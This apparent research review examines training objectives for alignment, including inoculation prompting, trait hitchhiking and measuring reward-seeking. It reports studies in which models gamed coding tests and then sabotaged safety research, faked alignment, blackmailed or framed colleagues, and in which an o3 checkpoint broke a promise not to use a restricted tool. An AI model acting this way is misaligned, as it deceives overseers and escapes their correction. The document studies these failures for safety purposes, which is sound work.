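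In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested inoculation with harmless training data, so the added requests for bad behaviour apparently came before good answers. This teaches a model to ignore the request, whereas in ordinary inoculation the request explains why the answer is bad. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well inoculation protects against flawed data.

### Inoculation when the reward encourages cheating

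The most important test for alignment is reinforcement learning with a reward that a model can exploit. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was inoculation, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

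Jose and Stastny replicated the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Learning to cheat made the model more misaligned. When the training prompt also said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model's scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The tests and rewards were the same, so the added sentence changed what the model learned from them.

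The researchers next tried to implant the same idea before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents, some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved more of its own cheating. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model with no protection. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five unprotected runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario.

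Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and that a modest amount of training can't undo such a link. Documents could create a new link, however. After training on documents which said that reward hackers favour judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat started to reason about ethics that way.

The documents also made cheating easier to learn, since the model learned it sooner, but misalignment increased. This is some evidence against the idea that inoculation works only by making bad behaviour less surprising. Unlike documents, a prompt can be removed after training. With a prompt, the model may learn to cheat only when told that cheating is allowed, while the documents include no such condition. This is only one interpretation of an experiment with one model and one set of tasks.

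Other results with reinforcement learning are mixed. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23 to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt, and lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning would have given them. The last two studies measured whether the cheating continued, but a method that fails to stop cheating could still prevent it from turning into sabotage or blackmail.

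### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

If inoculation ties bad behaviour to a prompt, a similar prompt might bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this happened after they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model seemed aligned without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told to be a truthful assistant. The same harmless instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

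In another test, they inoculated models against adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so with ordinary prompts, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the training instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the persona. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could easily miss the persona.

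Training a model on its own responses reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write obviously false answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set. With the training instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own responses showed no misalignment when given a harmless variant of the instruction or one with the opposite meaning. In a similar experiment, the benefit was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. These runs used SFT on a fixed set of responses, so they only approximate reinforcement learning.

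Any fixed prompt might help, simply because the model ties whatever it learns to that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to this effect. It can't explain the whole benefit, since unrelated instructions did much worse in both of the original studies.

### Recontextualisation

In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt is present when the model writes its responses, so it encourages the model to cheat, and the flawed reward then reinforces more cheating. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model write responses under one prompt and trains it on them under another. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the basic procedure.

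| Method | Prompt when the model writes | Prompt when the model trains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation | Permits cheating | Permits cheating |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages cheating | Permits cheating |

Suppose a model cheats in 80% of its responses when the prompt permits cheating and in 10% when the prompt discourages it. Inoculation samples responses with the permissive prompt, so about 80 of every 100 would contain cheating that training could reinforce. Recontextualisation samples with the discouraging prompt, so only about 10 would, though training would still pair those 10 with the permissive prompt. Both methods use the same reward function.

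The drawback is that training is no longer strictly on-policy. The response comes from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{discourage}})$, but the update changes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{permit}})$, and the two distributions may differ a lot. An honest answer that was likely under the first prompt could be unlikely under the second. Much of the benefit of on-policy training comes from using responses the policy would currently write, so a very permissive training prompt could reduce that benefit.

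### Does the content matter more?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) make the best case for working on the training data rather than the objective in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas and wanted to stop it from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing colleagues. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after SFT on different data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
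|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader test of alignment, although in that data the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma. The quality of the answers mattered as much as their subject. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and without that step the rate was 19%.

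All of these runs used the same kind of loss, so the differences between them came from the data. Those differences are much larger than any reliable difference between objectives in the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues also report similar effects from using the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. That suggests the effect of the content carries over from one method to another, but they give no figures. An answer with careful reasoning gives the model more information than an answer without it, so the study shows that a better signal can help a great deal. It didn't compare losses on equal terms, so it leaves open how much the form of the objective matters once the signal is fixed.

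Part of the improvement here also depended on which prompt the model saw during training. The researchers gave the model extra instructions to get answers with ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason that way unprompted. They also note that misalignment fell further when they trained on good answers that came after an instruction to be ruthless.

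Kutasov and colleagues also had more success with documents than Jose and Stastny. Training on texts about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The difference may have arisen because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it. The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason, since just 14 million tokens of stories helped.

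## Why do traits spread that the reward never mentions?

Models often pick up habits that their reward doesn't specify. Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that in training, the reward only sets the size and direction of the updates. When a response scores well, the update strengthens whatever computation produced it, and that computation need not involve any thought about reward. Turner therefore suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". A trained model may still have come to want reward and adopted whatever habits bring it, but Turner argued against taking this for granted, as several prominent writers had seemed to do by assuming that a reinforcement learning agent pursues reward by definition.

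*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training.

According to Turner, what a model learns depends on which computations led to its rewarded responses and on how much each update strengthened them. The form of the objective partly determines how much they are strengthened.

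### Could varied training favour reward-seeking?

Turner shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it still could. The main reply is that sufficiently varied training may favour models that do aim at reward. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. It could learn a separate trick for each, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Each success with this general habit may strengthen it on all 100 tasks, whereas success with a trick strengthens it on only one.

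The blog post *Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical toy model. It classifies every response as reward-seeking or not, and tracks how often the AI seeks reward in each environment and how well it performs when it does and when it doesn't. The more the AI uses either approach, the faster it improves at it, and it can eventually reach a perfect score with either. Gains in one environment carry over to similar ones.

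In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful than the ordinary skill and the skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if the two start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it transfers well between them. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

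This conclusion comes largely from the assumptions. The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. They also assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the cost of learning an extra skill, and added that arithmetic probably generalises well too, though it has nothing to do with reward. The post proposes experiments on language models but doesn't report any.

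The behavioural selection model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a broader version of this idea. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected, but how common it ends up also depends on how likely it was beforehand. That starting likelihood is one source of inductive bias.

### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measure selection directly in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, using George Price's 1970 equation for how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Breeders had long known that selecting for one trait can change others. Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

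For a language model, let $s(x,y)$ be the amount of some trait in a response, such as 1 if it praises the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average level at training step $t$ is $T_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s]$. Let $w$ be the factor by which one update changes a response's probability:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}.$$

If the prompts stay the same, the average of $w$ under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities still have to add up to 1. The new trait level is the average of $ws$ under the old policy, so

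$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_t}(w, s).$$

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to be the ones the update made more likely. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't explicitly target it.

The derivation assumes that a given response always has the same trait score. This holds for any trait a judge can score from the text alone. It may not hold for a trait measured inside the network, because an update can change the model's internal activity on the same text. In that case the equation needs a second term, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w\,\Delta s]$, where $\Delta s$ is the change in a response's score.

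The reward does not appear in the equation. It can affect the trait only by changing $w$, through the objective and the optimiser, so two objectives with the same reward can spread a trait by different amounts.

Suppose a model answers a maths question in one of four ways, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on praise, but the model happens to praise the user more often when it is right. The last two columns of the table give $w$ for two methods of training on this reward.

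| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Praise | $w$, RLHF optimum | $w$, gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Correct, no praise | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Wrong, with praise | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, no praise | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The first column of factors gives the optimum of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 2.47$. The average of $ws$ is $0.30 \times 1.20 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.44$. Subtracting the initial praise rate of 0.40 gives a covariance of 0.04. Praise rises from 40% to 44% of responses while accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

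The second column shows the result of a single gradient step on the average reward, with no KL penalty, for a policy that gives each response its own adjustable score. With a step size of 1.36, accuracy again rises to 60%, but praise rises to 46%. The RLHF optimum treats equally rewarded responses alike, whereas the gradient step raises the score of the more common correct answer most and lowers the score of the most common wrong answer most. Both effects favour praise here, but they could work against it with other starting probabilities. Clipping and normalisation can also change $w$.

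Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting. It holds for any update because it is algebra, but it can't forecast a training run because nobody can calculate $w$ until the update has happened.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues first trained a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The equation matched the results exactly, as it must when every probability is known. More usefully for practice, a sample of 64 responses per update was enough to estimate the total change to within about half a percentage point.

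They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", and the model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained models without suggestions. Each condition had three runs and used the same 1,600 questions.

One experiment measured how much the model relied on hints by giving it 512 new questions with a wrong hint, then changing the hint to a different wrong option. The measure was how much more often the model picked the first wrong option when the hint pointed to it. This difference is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them.

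Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect of changing the hint stayed near zero. Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The pattern makes sense as a way to earn reward. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time scores no better than guessing, while copying one that is right half the time scores twice as well. Doing the arithmetic properly would score higher still, but copying is probably much easier for such a small model to learn.

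Hint-following differs from floppy ears in foxes because copying a good hint does produce correct answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The experiment is good evidence that a correct reward can teach a bad habit, but weaker evidence that traits with no effect on the reward will spread in a language model only because they accompany good answers.

Every condition used the same objective and differed only in the accuracy of the hints, so the experiment shows the effect of the data rather than the loss. The objective was a simplified form of GRPO without clipping, a KL penalty or division by length, so the habit can develop without them.

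### Traits inside the network

A third experiment tracked internal features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve maths word problems from GSM8K. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features. Before training, they picked five features that were most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong ones, and five unrelated to correctness. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so training didn't change the feature scores of any given response.

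Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The sampled estimates again closely matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98. But the features stopped changing much after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. A trait's correlation with reward at the start of training may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens later. Soubki and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing half of the network is impractical in a real training run. Without freezing, the second term of the equation can matter.

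One suggestion is that developers track unwanted traits throughout training and subtract a penalty from the reward for any that spread. This would change the reward signal itself and work only for traits someone had thought to measure.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses these pressures as quantities researchers can measure and compare. The team tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL*, and perhaps also compare losses.

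### Measuring reward-seeking

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changes what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. This covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

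They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a certain feature of the code and the developers preferred its opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developers, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

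Suppose the model uses $f$ in 70% of its programs when only the grader likes it, and in 30% when only the developers like it. The gap is then 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that used $f$ more often when only the developers liked it would have a negative gap.

The contrast helps rule out simpler explanations. If the documents mentioned only the grader's taste, the model might adopt that taste because it assumed users shared it, or because the documents had made that feature more salient. The researchers used documents rather than prompts because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

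The study applied the method to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better, which should have widened the gaps between the other authorities too.

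The most worrying result came from a test in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The numbers are best read with some care because, on the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. A second test, on falsifying records, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

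The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were known. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Højmark and colleagues also report that models trained to please a particular authority favoured that authority on a set of short programming tasks.

These results show that a model's beliefs about reward can guide its behaviour, and that this influence can increase during training. They don't refute Turner, who argued only that reward need not become the goal. They also don't show that the form of the objective was responsible, since the researchers compared different amounts of training within a single run.

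### A failed replication

The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the o3 study during a training course, and concludes that RLVR did not make Olmo a reward seeker.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Højmark and colleagues followed a frontier reasoning model through a run aimed at capabilities, while vigji compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after its RLVR stage, which followed SFT and DPO. The training tasks were different, and o3 probably had more reinforcement learning on a wider range of them. If so, the toy model in *Physics of RL* would predict the difference in results, but it could equally have come from the base model or from how well each model absorbed the documents. Still,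 the Olmo result suggests that RLVR does not produce reward-seeking in every model.

Olmo 3 did pick up another trait that an answer check doesn't test for. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarked that it was being tested. The rate was only about 1% during pretraining. It rose sharply after SFT, fell almost to zero after DPO, and rose again with RLVR. The stages used different data as well as different losses, so the losses may not explain these changes. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same data at every stage. The version with about three more weeks of RLVR made such remarks roughly twice as often, an effect of the amount of training.

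Traits can also stay within the kind of situation that produced them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It helped with harmful requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. This misbehavior is much narrower than emergent misalignment, and it fits the view of Højmark and colleagues that reward-seeking depends on context. The researchers deliberately changed the training environments, including their flawed rewards.

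### Varying the loss

None of these experiments varied the loss while holding the data and the amount of training fixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing models trained with SFT, DPO and KTO on data in which an irrelevant feature accompanied the right answer. The strength of this false association was set at 10% or 90%. The tasks were maths, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents.

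Models often did worse when the false association was stronger, but not always. DPO and KTO could be relatively robust in maths, while SFT held up better on complex tasks that relied on a lot of context. No method was best throughout. This is some evidence that the choice of method affects which accidental features a model picks up. But unlike DPO and KTO, SFT doesn't learn from rejected responses, so part of the difference may come from the signal.

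The hint experiment would make a better test. Researchers could keep the questions, hints and correctness reward the same, train the model with different losses, and compare how often each version copied wrong hints once all of them had reached the same accuracy.

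## How should a loss for alignment training be chosen?

The kind of feedback a developer has and the size of their budget rule out many losses before any experiments. The developer needs to test the few that remain on their own model and data, because no loss has performed best in every setting.

### What kind of feedback is there?

When a program can check the answers, the usual choice is GRPO or a related method. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes GRPO as well suited to maths and code, where automatic rewards are available and training a value model takes a lot of compute.

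When people have compared two responses to the same prompt, a pairwise loss such as DPO is a sensible default, because pairwise losses did better in some experiments where the methods were well tuned.

Pairwise losses usually can't use data in which people judged each response alone, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A developer can always split pairs into single judgements, but can build pairs from single judgements only for prompts that have both a good and a bad response. Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice for single judgements, especially if one kind of judgement is much more common than the other. For numerical ratings, they suggest counting scores above a threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight.

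If the data already come in pairs, *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* favours DPO when the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are not. To keep KTO from missing difficult but correct examples, the paper recommends a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

A developer can estimate how noisy preference labels are by asking several people to label the same few hundred pairs. The advice to use KTO when labels are noisy rests mainly on theory, however. APO-Zero, a close relative of KTO, did worse than DPO on chat after a thorough search over settings for both. Noisy labels are a good reason to test KTO against DPO, with the choice depending on the results.

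Contradictory labels may also reflect real disagreement among annotators, in which case KTO with equal weights favours the majority's labels. Developers who want to respect both groups should be wary of treating the minority's labels as errors.

### What can the developer afford?

Training on fresh responses usually gives better results and less forgetting, but it takes much more compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. PPO used about 14 times as much machine time, and its average score was slightly lower. The team did not tune the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work.

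A compromise that takes less compute is to run DPO on pairs in which the current model wrote one of the responses. In Tülu 3, this gave better results than using only other models' responses.

The number of training runs a team can do also matters when choosing a loss. The Tülu 3 paper compared four losses on the same dataset, starting from a model with an average score of 55.7.

| Loss | Runs | Lowest score | Highest score |
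|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its length, had the best score and the worst. It was the only loss to beat the starting model, but it accounted for more than half of the runs. Cutting its training from three passes through the data to one raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3, but the team did not try the same change with ordinary DPO.

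Settings borrowed from another project may not work. On one mixture of preference data, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model did best with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. On another mixture, that rate scored 71.1, while a rate less than half as high scored 74.4. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the same institute's OLMo 2 models needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe. A developer with few runs should therefore prefer a loss that works over a wide range of settings, even if another loss has a slightly higher best score.

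### Which side effects would be costly?

A tutoring company might worry most about long wrong answers, while a company that runs automated agents might worry more about reward hacking. The table lists changes that reduced particular problems in earlier experiments, most of which used small models.

| Problem | Change that may help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests after DPO | Remove pairs of very similar responses | May discard most of the data |
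| Forgetting earlier skills | Train on fresh responses | Expensive to generate and score |
| Very long wrong answers | Drop GRPO's division by response length | Changes how much long answers count |
| Exploits that take several steps | Shorten the time horizon, as in MONA | Misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Loss of varied solutions | Add a term that balances solution methods | Needs another model to suggest the methods |
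| Cheating that spreads to other behaviour | Use inoculation prompts | Bad behaviour may return under similar prompts |

### What do open recipes use?

Published recipes usually combine several losses. The Tülu 3 team ran SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then RLVR with PPO. They chose DPO for the preference stage largely because it needed less compute. The recipe for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model replaced PPO with GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model at the RLVR stage.

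*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same three stages and gives clearer evidence for including DPO. For each preference pair, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The preferred responses were probably no better than the model's earlier training data, but contrasting them with much worse responses still helped. Since SFT never used the rejected responses, the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss.

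In another test, RLVR raised the score to 71.9 when it followed SFT and to 74.1 when it followed DPO. DPO without RLVR scored 72.7. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

For RLVR, the Olmo 3 team removed GRPO's KL penalty and its division by the standard deviation. They averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch to avoid GRPO's length bias, and they raised the upper clipping limit to allow larger increases in a token's probability. They didn't have the resources to test every combination, and they tried new algorithms mainly on maths. The recipe therefore shows that these choices work together, but not that each one is necessary.

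The team reports that removing the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation. Training on a mixture of tasks may have helped prevent it. When they trained only on following precise instructions, instruction-following improved but general chat scores fell. Training on the mixture improved instruction-following without lowering general chat scores.

Other teams have found only small differences between versions of GRPO. *Logics-STEM* (2026) compares GRPO with DAPO, a version with a higher upper clipping limit that gives every token for a prompt the same weight. On a model with 8 billion parameters, DAPO scored 2.1 and 3.3 points higher on two maths competitions and 0.6 points lower on a third. On three tests of science knowledge, the scores differed by less than half a point. The team chose DAPO, combined with a different method of estimating advantages, partly because its improvements were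 steadier.

A more recent recipe leaves out DPO. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon with SFT, then six stages of reinforcement learning on particular skills, and finally RLHF. For reasoning and coding they used GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's. They describe this as a practical choice for stability on long responses. They kept the KL penalty at or near zero.

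Chang and colleagues train first with the rewards that are hardest to exploit. They use maths and code checks early and the judge of open-ended answers last, so the policy has less time to learn to exploit the judge. They found that choosing prompts of suitable difficulty mattered more than using a new reinforcement learning objective, although they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full comparisons.

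The pattern is similar among developers of image generators. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the teams behind ten recent technical reports settled on SFT followed by a combination of DPO and GRPO, while new variants of reinforcement learning kept appearing. Such agreement is useful evidence that a recipe works, but weak evidence that it is the best one, because teams copy one another.

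### Faster learning or a higher ceiling?

A short experiment can favour a method that learns quickly over one that would eventually do better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these two effects in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and fitted a curve to its pass rate on held-out problems:

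$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 2$, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

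Their results for batch size show why the distinction matters. According to the fitted curves, a run with a batch size of 768 had made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while a run with a batch size of 2,048 had made only 21%. But the larger batch had a higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.610.

The type of loss is harder to classify. In a first round of short runs, Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time in a recipe similar to GRPO. GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO. CISPO caps the probability ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on each token's update, so a token whose ratio exceeds the cap still affects training, whereas DAPO's clip can remove its gradient.

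They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed each choice in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Returning to DAPO's loss no longer changed the ceiling by more than 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. But it slowed learning, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both curves had the same $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model would have made 77% of its gain with DAPO and 80% with CISPO by $2C_{\text{mid}}$.

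Numerical precision may explain part of the disagreement between the two rounds. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the probability ratios. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first round, but made little difference to the same model in the combined recipe. Khatri and colleagues report that the added precision helps losses like GRPO and DAPO most, so DAPO's early disadvantage may have come partly from numerical errors.

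The losses also differed in how much tuning they needed. DAPO's ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit, while CISPO did about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Small changes to GSPO's clipping range made little difference, but some runs suddenly failed, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not fix this for a larger model. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend CISPO, though they accept that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar ceiling.

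In the combined recipe, changing how the loss averages over responses or normalises advantages mainly affected how quickly performance approached its ceiling. But losses with similar ceilings can still produce different behaviour, such as the different lengths of wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Khatri and colleagues also focused on pass rates in maths, with some tests on code, so their ranking is weak evidence about safety. If a reward is easy to exploit, a higher ceiling may even be a bad sign.

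### A protocol for comparing losses

A developer can begin by comparing two or three suitable losses, using the same starting model, data and source of judgement for each. Each loss should get the same number of runs, over a range of settings that suits it. If a loss does best at the edge of its range, the developer should extend the range and give the other losses the same number of extra runs. The median run is worth reporting along with the best one, because the gap between them indicates how much the result depends on tuning.

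The developer should then retrain the model with each loss at its best setting, using at least three random seeds, and test the models on new prompts. The seed alone can affect scores substantially. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average score after SFT ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds.

The evaluations also add noise. The Olmo 3 team ran the same version of AlpacaEval repeatedly and found that scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. With one evaluation per model, two models would have to differ by about 3.5 points for the gap to exceed two standard deviations of the difference. With three evaluations of each, the gap would have to be about 2 points. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs.

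The same $\beta$ can restrain a model more under one loss than under another, so the developer should compare losses at equal KL divergence from the reference model as well as at their best scores. This requires saving checkpoints throughout training and measuring each one's divergence on its own answers to the same prompts. Matching divergence is also imperfect, so it helps to compare side effects at equal scores on the main task too.

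The same checkpoints can go through five further tests:

- For refusals, use harmful requests together with harmless ones that sound similar. A model that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful requests.
- For forgetting, use skills that the training data do not cover. In *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (2026), training Olmo 3 7B with GRPO on five different tasks lowered its average on five earlier benchmarks by 4.0 to 6.5 points. The on-policy version lowered it by 1.7 to 3.7 points.
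- For variety, sample many answers to each prompt and count how many differ in substance. It is also worth checking whether the model can still take another viewpoint when asked, a concern of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026).
- For reward hacking, use a judge or a set of checks that played no part in training. If the training reward keeps rising while this second score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.
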